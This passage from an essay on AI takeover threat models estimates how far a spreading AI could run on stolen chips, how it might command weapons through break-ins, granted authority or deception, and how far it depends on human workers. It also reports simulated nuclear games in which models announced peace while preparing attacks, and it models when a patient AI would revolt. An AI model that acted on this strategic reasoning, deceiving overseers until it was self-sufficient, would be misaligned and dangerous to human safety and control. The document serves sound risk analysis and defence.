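Following this advice can help protect an organisation, but it does less to protect the world as a whole, because a spreading AI doesn't need to get into any particular network. It can skip well-maintained networks and settle in those that still have old software and forgotten passwords. However, a network without suitable chips offers it little more than storage and a place from which to attack others. Good security therefore matters most at the fairly small number of organisations that own many AI chips.

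### How many copies stolen chips could run

The number of copies depends on the memory of the chips and the size of the model:

copies = number of chips ÷ chips needed per copy

Suppose an AI gained access to 10,000 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and a fifth of that memory had to stay free for computation. Each chip could then hold 64 gigabytes of weights. Leading developers do not publish the size of their models, so the last row of the table assumes a 1,000-gigabyte file. It also assumes Air and colleagues' hourly rental price for an H100 chip.

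| Model | Chips per copy | Copies on 10,000 chips | Yearly rent per copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 1 | 10,000 | $9,000–18,000 |
| Qwen3.5-122B (119 GB) | 2 | 5,000 | $44,000–70,000 |
| Assumed leading model (1,000 GB) | 16 | 625 | $350,000–560,000 |

One running copy can work on several tasks at once. If each of the 625 copies handled 20 tasks, the AI would be working on 12,500, about as many as a large company has staff. This is far below the hundreds of millions of copies in Karnofsky's argument, where he assumed that the AI kept all the computing power used to train it. Doubling the file size would halve the number of copies, and compressing the weights to half their size would double the number.

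Renting 10,000 H100s costs $25,000 to $40,000 an hour, so somebody would soon notice if an AI took over that many. An AI that took 16 chips at each of 625 sites would attract less attention at each one, but it would have to break into 625 sites with that much hardware. A few dozen copies of a large model seem a more realistic start than a few thousand. Even a few dozen might do serious harm, or earn enough money to run more.

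### What Conficker left behind

Earlier malware gives some idea of how long a clean-up takes. Conficker, a worm that attacked Windows computers, appeared in November 2008, about a month after Microsoft had released a patch for the weakness it used. It infected several million machines within months. Estimates vary because investigators counted internet addresses rather than machines. The infected machines formed a botnet, a network of computers that take orders from an attacker without their owners' knowledge.

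In early 2009 security companies, researchers and the organisations that manage internet addresses began blocking the addresses the worm would use to receive instructions. This largely worked, and the botnet never did the damage people had feared. But almost six years later, close to a million machines were still infected, although a patch and free removal tools had existed for nearly all that time. Many owners did not know or did not care, since their computers still did what they wanted.

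Cutting off the orders sent to Conficker was enough to make it mostly harmless, because the infected machines could do little without them. A copy of an AI can make its own plans as long as it has its weights and chips to run on, so blocking its connection to other copies would leave each of them still working alone. For this reason, Guan and colleagues stress that their worm had no single point of control whose removal would stop it.

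In another respect, an AI would be easier to clear out than Conficker was. A million machines could stay infected because the worm caused their owners almost no loss, whereas a running copy of a large model occupies hardware worth tens of thousands of dollars or more. A stored copy is harder to find, because a 119-gigabyte file fits on a cheap memory stick, uses no power and shows no activity until someone, or some forgotten program, loads it onto suitable chips. If people searched every large collection of chips, they could probably find most of the running copies within weeks, but they could never be sure they had found every stored file.

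### What spreading removes, and what it leaves

Once an AI has spread to other people's servers, its developer alone can no longer stop it, because deleting the company's own copy leaves the others running. Those servers belong to owners in many countries, most of whom have done nothing wrong and need their computers for other things.

The physical position changes much less. Every running copy still sits on particular chips, in a building with an address, a power supply and a cable to the outside. At this stage, people own the building and can walk into it. They can wipe a server, end a rental contract or unplug one rack without disrupting a nearby hospital, and they need to shut down whole networks only if they cannot tell which machines the AI is using. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC, in its annual review, expects defenders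 to keep the "structural advantage" for much the same reason, because they own the systems, can change them and can decide what counts as acceptable behaviour there. The agency added that defenders will keep this advantage only if they invest in it.

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, also see chips as the main point for governments to intervene. They warn that powerful models could become impossible to control if their weights spread, and that chips will get harder to track the longer governments wait to start. They hope household computers could stay exempt from monitoring, unless advanced models have already spread widely or dangerous work comes to need very little computing power.

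The second condition deserves the most attention. Air and colleagues note that the best consumer graphics chips, the kind people buy for games, can already run the smaller Qwen models. No such model is close to superintelligence. But if a dangerous model ever fits on a gaming computer, the number of places to search would rise from thousands of buildings to many millions of homes, and an AI could survive as Conficker did, on machines whose owners never check them.

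## Weapons: how much force could pass out of human hands

An AI that commanded weapons could keep people away from the machines it runs on. No armed force is known to have given an AI that much control, but several have automated parts of the work.

### One strike, step by step

A strike begins with a sensor, such as a satellite or a drone's camera. A person or program picks a target from what the sensor shows, and someone decides whether to attack it. A weapon then hits the target, and a second look at the site shows whether the attack worked. Soldiers call this sequence the "kill chain".

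A human is "in the loop" if the weapon cannot attack until a person approves the target. A human is "on the loop" if the weapon attacks by itself but a supervisor can stop it, and "out of the loop" if nobody can step in after launch. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* roughly matches the first two to the Pentagon's categories of semi-autonomous and operator-supervised weapons. The Pentagon's third category, the autonomous weapon, can select and attack targets without further intervention once someone has activated it.

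| Step | What machines can do in late 2026 | Human role |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Fly the camera and sort the images | Absent for most images |
| Choosing a target | Propose and rank targets | Usually approves |
| Attacking | Chase a chosen target after losing the radio signal; in some weapons, find the target too | Approves, can veto or is absent, depending on the weapon |
| Assessing damage | Help to judge the result | Usually decides whether to strike again |

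A person in the loop guarantees little if that person has only seconds to decide and only a screen to go by. In March 2003, a US Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet near the Kuwaiti border and killed both airmen. The battery's computer had classified the jet as an incoming missile, and the crew accepted the classification.

### What armed forces have automated

Weapons that find their own targets are older than the current AI boom. The Israeli Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s, circles over an area until an enemy radar switches on, then crashes into the radar without anyone approving that particular target.

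In Ukraine, jamming has pushed both sides towards more autonomous drones, because a drone that needs a pilot is useless once it loses the signal. In Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators chose the targets on their screens, but the drones could carry on without a signal. According to Just Security, Russia's V2U drone, in use since February 2025, can find and hit a target without an operator.

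In August 2026, the New York Times reported that a fully autonomous Russian drone had killed three Ukrainian civilians. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, who wants a ban on such weapons, doubts that the drone was fully autonomous. In the Jacobin interview *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), he pointed out that people had designed it to home in on gas tanks and had fired it towards a particular filling station. For him, the civilian deaths were new, and so was the use of a widely available Nvidia chip to guide the drone, which suggested that others could build the same thing.

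People cannot recall a drone that flies without a radio link, and a rogue AI could not redirect it in flight either. The AI would have to tamper with the drone before launch or influence the people who launch it.

AI has gone further in choosing targets. US forces used an Anthropic chatbot to identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, according to a Washington Post report cited in NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026). That is about one target every 86 seconds. Nobody outside the armed forces knows how long the checks took, but if a proper check took one team 20 minutes, about 14 teams would have had to work round the clock to check every target.

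In the first days of that war, the United States mistakenly struck a girls' school that its records listed as a military site. The records were reportedly out of date (NOTUS, *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). A person who checks a target against the same outdated records will probably approve it. A human check is therefore much more useful if the person can consult information that the machine did not supply.

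Swarms also stretch human attention. The American company Anduril advertises groups of its Altius drones that find and track targets together under one operator. Its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still made the final decision on each attack, so the drones were capable of more autonomy than their users allowed. Users could drop that restriction with an order and perhaps a change to a software setting, without buying new drones.

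### The American rules, and who may set limits

The main US policy is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon that cannot finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended must break off or ask an operator. Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding.

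The directive exempts supervised weapons from the senior review if they defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden attacks and fire at objects rather than people. It does not apply at all to cyber weapons or unarmed drones. It also covers only weapon systems, whereas much of the new automation is in the software that shows people where to aim. Just Security expects that autonomy may in future lie mainly in the network that links many weapons, which a rule about individual weapons would not cover well.

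A Pentagon official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". But the directive contains no general ban on autonomous weapons. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the 2012 version did not require a human in the loop and never used the phrase. The official may be right about what US forces do. According to Just Security, there are no reports that they have fielded a fully autonomous offensive weapon. But if this restraint is only a habit, they can abandon it without changing the directive.

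In June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. The Pentagon had published no new version by late September, according to Tan Jingjing (2026) of the Chinese news agency Xinhua. It has also revised its separate doctrine on choosing targets. Under the current rules, people initiate action, but Sputnik (2026), a Russian state outlet relaying Western press reports, described a possible future move to action that AI initiates under human control.

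The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over who may limit the military use of a commercial model. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that on 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to allow its models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon rejected those limits on 27 February, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026). In early March, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", which restricted the use of its technology in military contracts, according to a Reuters report that Fudan University cites.

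Trump's June order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), goes further. It says no company may be able to disable or alter an AI that the forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The military reason is obvious, since a supplier could otherwise switch off an army's equipment in the middle of a war. An intruder could also find and use a remote off switch. But the order removes a safeguard outside the chain of command. If a rogue AI deceived the officials who must give approval, the developer could no longer disable or alter it on its own.

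### Three routes to commanding force

An AI could come to command weapons by breaking into them, by receiving authority over them or by deceiving the people who have it.

Breaking in requires access to the control system of each kind of weapon. The OpenAI models that got through AISI's hardest simulated company network in late 2026 show that the general skill is now plausible. But armed forces are harder to break into than a company, because their drones come from many makers, some important networks have no internet connection, and a towed gun may have no computer at all. The directive also requires protection against tampering.

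Shared software would make the AI's task easier, because one corrupted update could reach thousands of weapons. The Federation of American Scientists reported at the time that the 2012 directive listed infiltration of the supply chain among the causes of weapon failure, along with jamming and false signals. But break-ins tend to be discovered. Once a few drones had attacked their owners, crews everywhere would take the batteries out of the rest, so the AI would probably have to seize most of the weapons it needed at the first attempt.

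A rogue AI wouldn't need to break into weapons systems if a government gave it authority over them. A government might do so if it believed that machines decide better or faster and the AI's record supported that belief. An AI that was prepared to wait could build such a record by doing its job well. The United States is bringing its scattered drone programmes together under a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which should begin operating by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). A four-star officer will lead it, and the plan does not put an AI in charge. But one headquarters with common systems would give an AI more to run, if its commanders ever let it, than separate programmes would.

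People can block this route by keeping some decisions for themselves. They could let an AI plan attacks but approve each one, or let it fly drones but hand out the ammunition one day's supply at a time. They would also need a way to recall the weapons over a channel that the AI doesn't manage, because otherwise an order to stop the AI would have to pass through the AI itself.

Deception needs the least access to machines. An AI could forge an order, or it could falsify the information that honest officers rely on so that they ordered the attack it wanted. The officers would already have fuel, mechanics and troops. But the AI would have to keep its story consistent among people who talk to each other, and soldiers who found they had fired on their own side would start asking questions.

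Requiring several people to approve an attack helps only if they have separate sources of information. Suppose a forgery fools each of three officers half the time. If they check it independently, it fools all three one time in eight, but if they all look at the same false screen, it may fool all three half the time. Adding a telephone line that doesn't run through the AI's network, or sending someone to look, can therefore help more than requiring a fourth officer's approval.

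Of the three, granted authority seems the most likely way for an AI to gain lasting command, because governments are already choosing to automate more of the kill chain. Deception may be enough for a single attack. Breaking in seems the weakest basis for long-term control, since everyone affected would know they had lost their weapons and try to stop supplying them.

### How long a captured force would last

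An AI that commanded weapons would still have to keep them working. A small battery-powered quadcopter flies for perhaps half an hour. An Abrams tank runs out of fuel after roughly 400 kilometres, and a fighter jet needs several hours of maintenance for every hour in the air. People do most of the refuelling, loading and repair. If they refused, an AI that had seized 10,000 single-use attack drones and used 1,000 a day would run out in ten days.

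A force that would run out of supplies in ten days could still do enormous damage before then, even within a day. It could also threaten or pay people to keep supplying it. But an AI trying to keep people away from its data centres would have to guard them for as long as it wanted to run, while the people outside could choose when to attack and could shell the power lines from a distance. A long conflict would therefore favour the humans, if they kept control of the fuel depots and ammunition stores.

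Separate communications matter for the same reason. If troops can receive orders only through a network the AI has entered, they may stay in barracks or fight the wrong enemy. With old radios, paper maps and a plan agreed beforehand, they can still act together. They would fight less efficiently than a modern army, but they might only need to reach a substation.

### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the hardest for an AI to seize directly. States keep the systems that carry launch orders separate from ordinary networks. In an American missile silo's control centre, two officers must authenticate the order and turn their keys together. Submarine crews have similar procedures. An AI would have to get past both the codes and the people without being able to practise first.

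In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first such statement the two countries' leaders had made together, but it is not a treaty and has no means of checking compliance. In September 2025, a global commission of experts urged that no AI should ever be able to authorise a nuclear strike, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. The draft US defence bill that a Senate committee approved in June 2026 would also bar AI from any decision to launch, but the Arms Control Association points out that it would not bar AI from choosing nuclear targets.

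The more likely danger is that a false warning leads people to launch the weapons themselves. In November 1979, screens at the US air defence headquarters showed a massive Soviet attack because a training scenario had got into the live system. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system showed five American missiles on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reported the warning as a false alarm, partly because he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles.

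People recognised both warnings as false by checking them against other evidence. In 1979, officers checked the satellites and radars, which showed nothing. The other warning showed only five missiles, which was implausible as an attack. A superintelligence that wanted a false warning to be believed would try to make the sensors agree and would simulate a more plausible attack. Separate sensors with separate software would make this much harder. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, which leaves a president perhaps ten minutes to decide. A state can give itself more time by keeping forces that would survive a first strike, so that it need not launch on a warning alone.

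A rogue AI would have reason to avoid nuclear war, which would destroy power stations, chip factories and probably many of the machines it runs on. It might gain more from a threat, or from a crisis that kept governments busy with each other. An AI that isn't rogue could still produce a false warning because of an ordinary software fault. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) recommends independent review, audit logs and tests with human operators for AI that works close to nuclear systems.

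### What happened when models played nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) provides some evidence on how models would advise a leader. Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in two-player games. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

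Every turn had three phases. The model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, and then announced an intention and chose an action. The action did not have to match the announced intention. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear attack. Occasionally the game simulated an accident by replacing a chosen action with a more violent one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

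The models often announced peaceful intentions while preparing to attack. None ever chose to give way or withdraw, even under acute pressure, and at most they reduced the violence. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. All-out nuclear attack was rare but did occur.

Deadlines greatly changed the results. Claude Sonnet 4 won all its open-ended games against other models but only a third of those with a deadline. GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games and 75% of those with a deadline. Payne describes one model that seemed passive until a deadline threatened it with defeat, and then became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons. Tests using only open-ended games would have made it look much safer than it was.

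These percentages each come from four to eight games, so they are poor estimates of how often a model would win. The finding that no model ever gave way is stronger because it covers all 21 games. But no people played, so the games cannot show whether human leaders would have done better under the same rules. Payne cites a 2024 comparison by Lamparth and colleagues, in which models were markedly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis. Those models were also very sensitive to how the researchers described the scenario.

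The games also can't show what a model would do with real weapons. The models may have treated the crisis as fiction, in which a dramatic move has no real consequences. Every game also ended with a winner, whereas a real nuclear war might have none. Payne assigned the models the role of leader, so the games don't show whether an AI would try to take command by itself. They are better evidence of what could happen if a government asked a model for advice in a crisis and followed it.

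### Flash war

Two automated systems can also get into a fight that neither side's commanders wanted. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who writes on autonomous weapons, calls this a "flash war", after the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour.

A harmless case from 2011 shows the mechanism. Two booksellers on Amazon let software set the price of a textbook about flies. One program priced its copy at 0.9983 times the other's, and the second priced its copy at about 1.27 times the first's. Each round therefore multiplied the price by

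0.9983 × 1.27 ≈ 1.27,

and it passed $23 million before anyone stepped in. Both programs did what their owners had told them to do. The fault lay in the combination, which neither owner could have found by testing one program alone.

Weapons could interact in the same way if each side's systems answered an attack with a slightly stronger one. If each exchange increased the violence by 27%, ten exchanges would make it about 11 times as great. Governments would have more than a week to call each other if an exchange took a day, but if it took a second, all ten would be over before an officer had read the first alert. Commanders would also find it hard to stop halfway, since each side would see mainly the other's attacks.

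The flash crash ended after an exchange automatically paused trading in one important contract for five seconds. In a war, no similar authority can make both sides pause. Two enemies could each build an automatic pause into their own weapons, but the side that paused first might lose the battle, and neither could easily check that the other had built one.

The main objection is that states have strong reasons to keep a veto over their weapons. Governments want to choose when they go to war, and officers dislike weapons that might hit their own side. The record supports this so far. Weapons like the Harpy have existed for more than thirty years without starting a war, and Anduril's customers reportedly kept a person in charge of decisions that its drone could have made. Fighting a war also takes more missiles than are already loaded, and the people who load the rest can refuse.

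The objection is weakest where there is no time for a veto. A missile that skims the sea at 300 metres a second may appear over a ship's horizon only 90 seconds before it hits, and a crew would have far less time for each missile in a swarm. Navies therefore let their close-range guns fire automatically, and the American directive exempts such defences from senior review. These guns shoot only at things that are about to hit the ship, so a mistake usually destroys an aircraft rather than starting a war. The risk would be much greater if a navy let its retaliatory missiles launch automatically too.

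## Production: whether an AI could maintain itself without people

A captured drone force would run out of ammunition unless it was resupplied, and the data centres that run an AI would fail in time without upkeep. People run the power stations, chip plants and mines, and they do nearly all the repairs. An AI that harmed these people would harm itself, and they could weaken it just by staying at home. If an AI had taken over only networks or weapons, people might still defeat it by refusing to work, but that would fail against an AI whose machines did all these jobs.

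In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR proposed that an AI population counts as "self-sufficient" if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. AIs would have to reach this point before they could kill everyone and survive. Cotra adds that they might take over the world earlier and keep control while still needing people for important physical tasks.

### What one data centre depends on

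The table follows the supply chain of a data centre back to the mines. The last column is a rough estimate of how long the AI could carry on if only the people at that step stopped work.

| Step | What machines do now | What still needs hands | Time before it hurts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Balance the grid, start and stop generators | Repairing lines, turbines and transformers | Days to weeks |
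| Cooling | Run pumps and fans | Changing filters, fixing leaks | Weeks to months |
| Spare parts | Detect faults, move work to other chips | Replacing most failed parts | Months to years |
| Chips | Carry and process the wafers | Repairing and adjusting the equipment | Years |
| Lithography machines | Make many of the components | Assembly, installation and servicing | Years |
| Raw materials | Drive trucks and trains at some mines | Maintenance and unusual jobs | Years |

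Hardware faults are common in large data centres. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips in 2024, the work was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Software handled most of the interruptions by restarting the job, but somebody has to replace a failed chip. An AI could manage without replacements for a long time. If a tenth of its remaining chips failed each year, 59% would still work after five years.

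Making new chips is much harder. In a modern chip plant, overhead vehicles carry the silicon wafers between machines, and people mostly deal with whatever goes wrong, often using knowledge that isn't written down. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with Cotra, the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee imagines that every worker in the semiconductor industry vanishes, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because it is profitable, and that a capable enough AI could work out the rest by trial and error. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC had a mild version of Lee's problem when it built a plant in Arizona. It had all its documents but still flew in technicians from Taiwan, and it started production later than planned.

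The most advanced chip plants also need lithography machines that print circuit patterns onto wafers with extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Each has more than 100,000 parts, and ASML's engineers install and service the machines at customers' plants. Driverless trucks haul iron ore in Western Australia, but mechanics maintain them. Lee points out that such jobs are scattered around the world. If the AI needs something from a mine in Chile, someone has to be there to do the work that robots can't.

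The steps that are hardest to automate are therefore mostly the ones the AI could go longest without. If workers at every chip plant went on strike, the AI would still run for years, while a strike by power workers might stop it within weeks, along with nearly everything else. To avoid depending on power workers, the AI could move to sites with their own solar panels and batteries, which can run for years with little maintenance.

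### What robots can do in late 2026

Factories worldwide had 5 million industrial robots in use in 2025 and installed more than 600,000 that year, 59% of them in China, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). Most industrial robots are arms that repeat a programmed movement in a fixed place. The federation expects annual installations to reach 806,000 in 2029. At that growth rate, annual installations would double in a little over nine years. The federation also counted almost 250,000 professional service robots shipped in 2025, nearly half of them for transport and logistics.

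Humanoid robots, which could in principle use tools and stairs made for people, are far rarer. Companies sold about 7,000 in 2025, not counting consumer and military models, and many of those went to laboratories and firms that wanted training data, according to *Seven thousand humanoid robots sold worldwide in 2025* (Kitson, 2026). *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, puts the year's total production at about 16,000. Humanoids do less useful work than robotic arms, but their production has been doubling every six months, compared with every eight years for arms.

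The robots' skills are improving quickly from a low level. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) says the California company Figure reported in September 2026 that its humanoids had completed 56% of trials in 30 homes they had never seen. The tasks were tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds, and a trial counted as complete only if the robot finished the whole task. A model trained without Figure's data on human behaviour completed 9%. But a repair is usually a chain of tasks. If a job had ten steps and the robot completed each one 56% of the time, it would finish the job without an error on 0.3% of attempts. At 99% per step, the figure would be 90%. A robot can try again after dropping a towel, but a mistake inside a live substation may destroy the robot and the equipment.

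Figure's robot at a BMW factory in South Carolina moves components from containers into trolleys, but BMW says the robot is still slower than its human workers (Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026)). Ben Armstrong of MIT told the New York Times that humanoids can be a "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem", because simpler machines do many repetitive jobs more cheaply. Since 2001, the Japanese company Fanuc has had production lines where robots make robot parts, reportedly unattended for up to 30 days, though people still supply and repair the lines.

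Cotra thinks that humanoids are held back mainly by poor brains, but Lee also doubts their bodies. He points to the human hand's sense of touch, and to how a human body works for decades while a prototype needs repair after a few days. Some evidence from China supports Lee. At a training centre in Liuzhou, people wearing headsets steer humanoids through simple jobs. Even with a human brain in control, an experienced trainer gets one usable movement in 50 attempts and a novice one in 300, according to Reuters' *China’s humanoid robots aren’t smart enough to take your job* (2026). The centre may set a higher standard for training data than a factory would for the same movement, and the headset and controllers may cause some of the failures. The result still suggests that a brilliant AI operating today's humanoids would often be clumsy.

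### The industrial explosion

If robots could do all the work of making robots, their number could grow exponentially. The best-known analysis of this "industrial explosion" is a 2025 essay by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought. They expect three stages. First, AI directs human labour, perhaps by giving workers instructions through an earpiece. Davidson and Hadshar think this could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers, and with present physical technology robot factories could copy themselves about once a year. Finally, very small machines build things almost molecule by molecule and copy themselves in days or weeks. This last estimate is based on experience curves, which track how costs fall as an industry produces more, and on how fast living things reproduce. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*,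 Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doubling and how natural resources would limit it.

An AI in the first stage would be richer and better armed, but it would depend on people at least as much as before. It would stop needing their work only in the second stage.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reaches a similar doubling time by another method. He uses the mathematician John von Neumann's method for calculating the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it makes all its own inputs. He applies it to US government tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what equipment it holds. To double in a year, an economy must replace what wears out and produce as many new machines and buildings as it already has. Today's economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of its output and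 extra factories would have no workers. With robot workers and full reinvestment, Binder finds that output could double roughly every year, or in well under two years once he allows for construction delays. If half the output went to consumption, doubling would take 20 months.

Binder also gives a reason to expect heavy investment in robots. A $30,000 robot that did the work of a person paid $30 an hour would pay for itself after 1,000 hours, or six weeks of continuous work. A robot that worked at half a person's speed for half the day would need 24 weeks, which most investors would still accept.

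The first doubling would be slower, because the economy starts with few autonomous robots and few of the machine tools that make them. Binder expects electricity generation to double in about four years and to double again in another two. But the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo said in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez that superintelligent systems could create a robot economy within months by converting car factories. Denain and Rivière found that refitting one American car plant takes six to ten months and that building a new factory in China takes six to nine. A few months might therefore be enough to convert the first factories, but probably not to create a whole robot economy. However, Denain and Rivière assumed ordinary human management, so their figures don't show how much faster a superintelligence could go.

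Binder's estimate concerns how fast production could grow, not whether it could continue without people. He argues that tasks which resist automation would matter little at first. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers, since everyone whose job had been automated could move to the remaining tasks. This is a good answer to economists who doubt the growth rate, but an economy 20 times today's size would still stop if the people doing those tasks stopped working. Lee expects robots to do 95% to 99% of many jobs, with people doing the rest for a long time. If he is right, an AI could control enormous industrial capacity for years and still be vulnerable to a strike.

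### From one million robots to one billion

Suppose the world had one million general-purpose robots, fewer than the 1.2 million humanoids that Bank of America expects companies to ship in 2030. If the number doubled every year, then after n years it would be

1 million × 2^n.

After ten years there would be about a billion robots. If their number doubled every three months instead, reaching a billion would take two and a half years.

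This assumes that every part doubles too. Robots need reducers, the precision gears that turn a motor's fast, weak spin into a slow, strong movement at the joint. Denain and Rivière count six planetary reducers in a fairly simple humanoid, and the world makes about 3 million a year, so

3 million ÷ 6 = 500,000 humanoids a year,

even if every other buyer went without. They think that a surge in demand could plausibly raise the limit to between 5 and 15 million a year by 2030. The table shows what each limit does to a fleet that would otherwise double yearly, in millions of robots, if none wears out.

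| Years | No limit | 15 million new robots a year | 500,000 new robots a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 3 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 106 | 6 |

With the higher limit, growth looks exponential for four years and then linear. Faster doubling would make little difference once the limit applied. A fleet that could otherwise double every three months would have 34 million robots after two and a half years, rather than a billion.

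Wear lowers the numbers further, because new robots eventually do no more than replace broken ones:

largest possible fleet = robots made per year × years each one lasts.

At 15 million new robots a year, the fleet would level off at 75 million if each robot lasted five years, and at 15 million if each lasted one. Lee therefore cares as much about repairs as about production, since a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week adds almost nothing to the fleet.

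Capable robots could raise this limit by building more reducer factories. These are easier to build than chip factories because reducers need tolerances of micrometres rather than nanometres and don't require clean rooms. Growth would then speed up again until it met the next shortage, perhaps of electricity or chips. Binder doubts that raw materials would stop it, since mining makes up only about 1% of output and even large cost increases would slow growth little. A scarce part seems more likely to delay the billionth robot by years than to prevent it, but people might still be able to refuse to cooperate during those years.

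### A human veto and a patient AI

Some people find this dependence reassuring because they think it gives human workers a veto for as long as the AI needs them. Lee's median estimate is that AI will become self-sufficient in 50 years. He sees less than a 10% chance that this happens within 20 years and a 10% or 20% chance that it never does. Cotra thinks it will more likely than not happen within ten years.

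The veto also works only if people use it together. Workers have gone on strike over machines, and Carscoops mentions a strike at Hyundai, which owns the robot maker Boston Dynamics. Those workers were defending their jobs against a visible threat, but power workers would face a much harder choice if asked to black out their own cities because an AI might be dangerous.

An AI that needs people now but expects to need them less later has a reason to cooperate until then. It would keep the power on, design better robots and give nobody a reason to strike. Companies want automation anyway, so its help would look like good service. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* argues that an AI would also be in no hurry after people had lost control, and could have billions of years to carry out its plans.

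Before then, waiting is riskier. Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of winning a revolt today and would have an 80% chance in ten years, when robots do the repairs. If it has a 15% risk each year of being discovered or replaced, its chance of lasting ten years is 0.85^10, or about 20%. Waiting then gives it a 16% chance of winning (0.2 × 0.8), better than the 10% it has now. If the yearly risk were 20%, waiting would give it only about a 9% chance, and it would do better to revolt at once, while workers could still refuse to help it. These invented figures show how better detection could bring a revolt forward. An AI that expected its successors to share its goals would have less reason to avoid replacement and could wait longer.

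The two views are compatible, because people could hold a veto for 20 years and then lose it. To measure how much of that veto remains, Cotra wants someone to map the whole AI production chain and count the people it needs, then repeat the count every few years. She guesses that it needs tens of millions today. A cheaper first test would be to keep people out of one data centre and its power plant for three months and record what broke. Lee would change his mind if cheap, easily repaired humanoid robots spread quickly. If robotics advanced but few companies bought humanoids, he would take it as a sign that people remained essential.

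It is harder to test whether an AI is waiting to turn against people until it no longer needs their work, because until then it would behave like a loyal one. Researchers could place a model in simulated companies that depend on human workers to different degrees and see whether it treats people worse when it needs them less. Worse treatment would be a serious warning, but finding no difference would prove little, because a patient AI might recognise the test.

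### Workers under threat or on the payroll

Cotra points out that an AI could manipulate or coerce some people into building what it needed, possibly in secret. She argues that once it needs only thousands or hundreds of people, coerced workers or willing defectors could be enough to keep it going.

Lee accepts that an AI could one day run a society in which people wore cameras and earpieces and did exactly as they were told. He thinks this might become possible a decade or more before robots could replace human workers. However, he doubts that people would put up with it, and he thinks the AI would need tens of millions of them. Earpieces would also weaken experts' power to block the AI by refusing to work, because it could replace a striking engineer with anyone able to use basic tools and tell them what to do.

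People can be forced to work on a very large scale. By 1944, Nazi Germany had more than 7 million foreign workers and prisoners of war in its economy, most of them by force. But it needed a vast number of guards, police and officials, and some of the workers slowed down or sabotaged production. An AI with drones and cameras might need fewer guards, but it would first have to gain control of the weapons, and it would then depend on the people it was threatening to keep them supplied.

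Paying people to do the work looks easier. Ten thousand workers at $100,000 a year would cost $1 billion, which a large company could afford, and the workers would not need to know who employed them. Ten million workers at $20,000 a year would cost $200 billion and would be hard to hide. The AI would also need banks to accept its money and shops to accept the workers' money. Once governments declared the AI an enemy, they could freeze its accounts and prosecute people who worked for it, so paying workers would probably work best before anyone knew there was a conflict.

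Researchers could safely test whether people would do physical work for an unidentified customer. They could hire people through an anonymous company for harmless but odd jobs, such as moving servers between warehouses at night, and measure how many asked who the customer was, how many refused and how many reported the job. They could not ethically run a similar experiment on coercion, so they would have to use evidence from past strikes, occupations and forced labour. The most useful figure would be the number of guards needed for each skilled worker, because it would indicate how much force an AI would need to control to keep its power stations running through threats.

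## Monitoring: how soon people would notice

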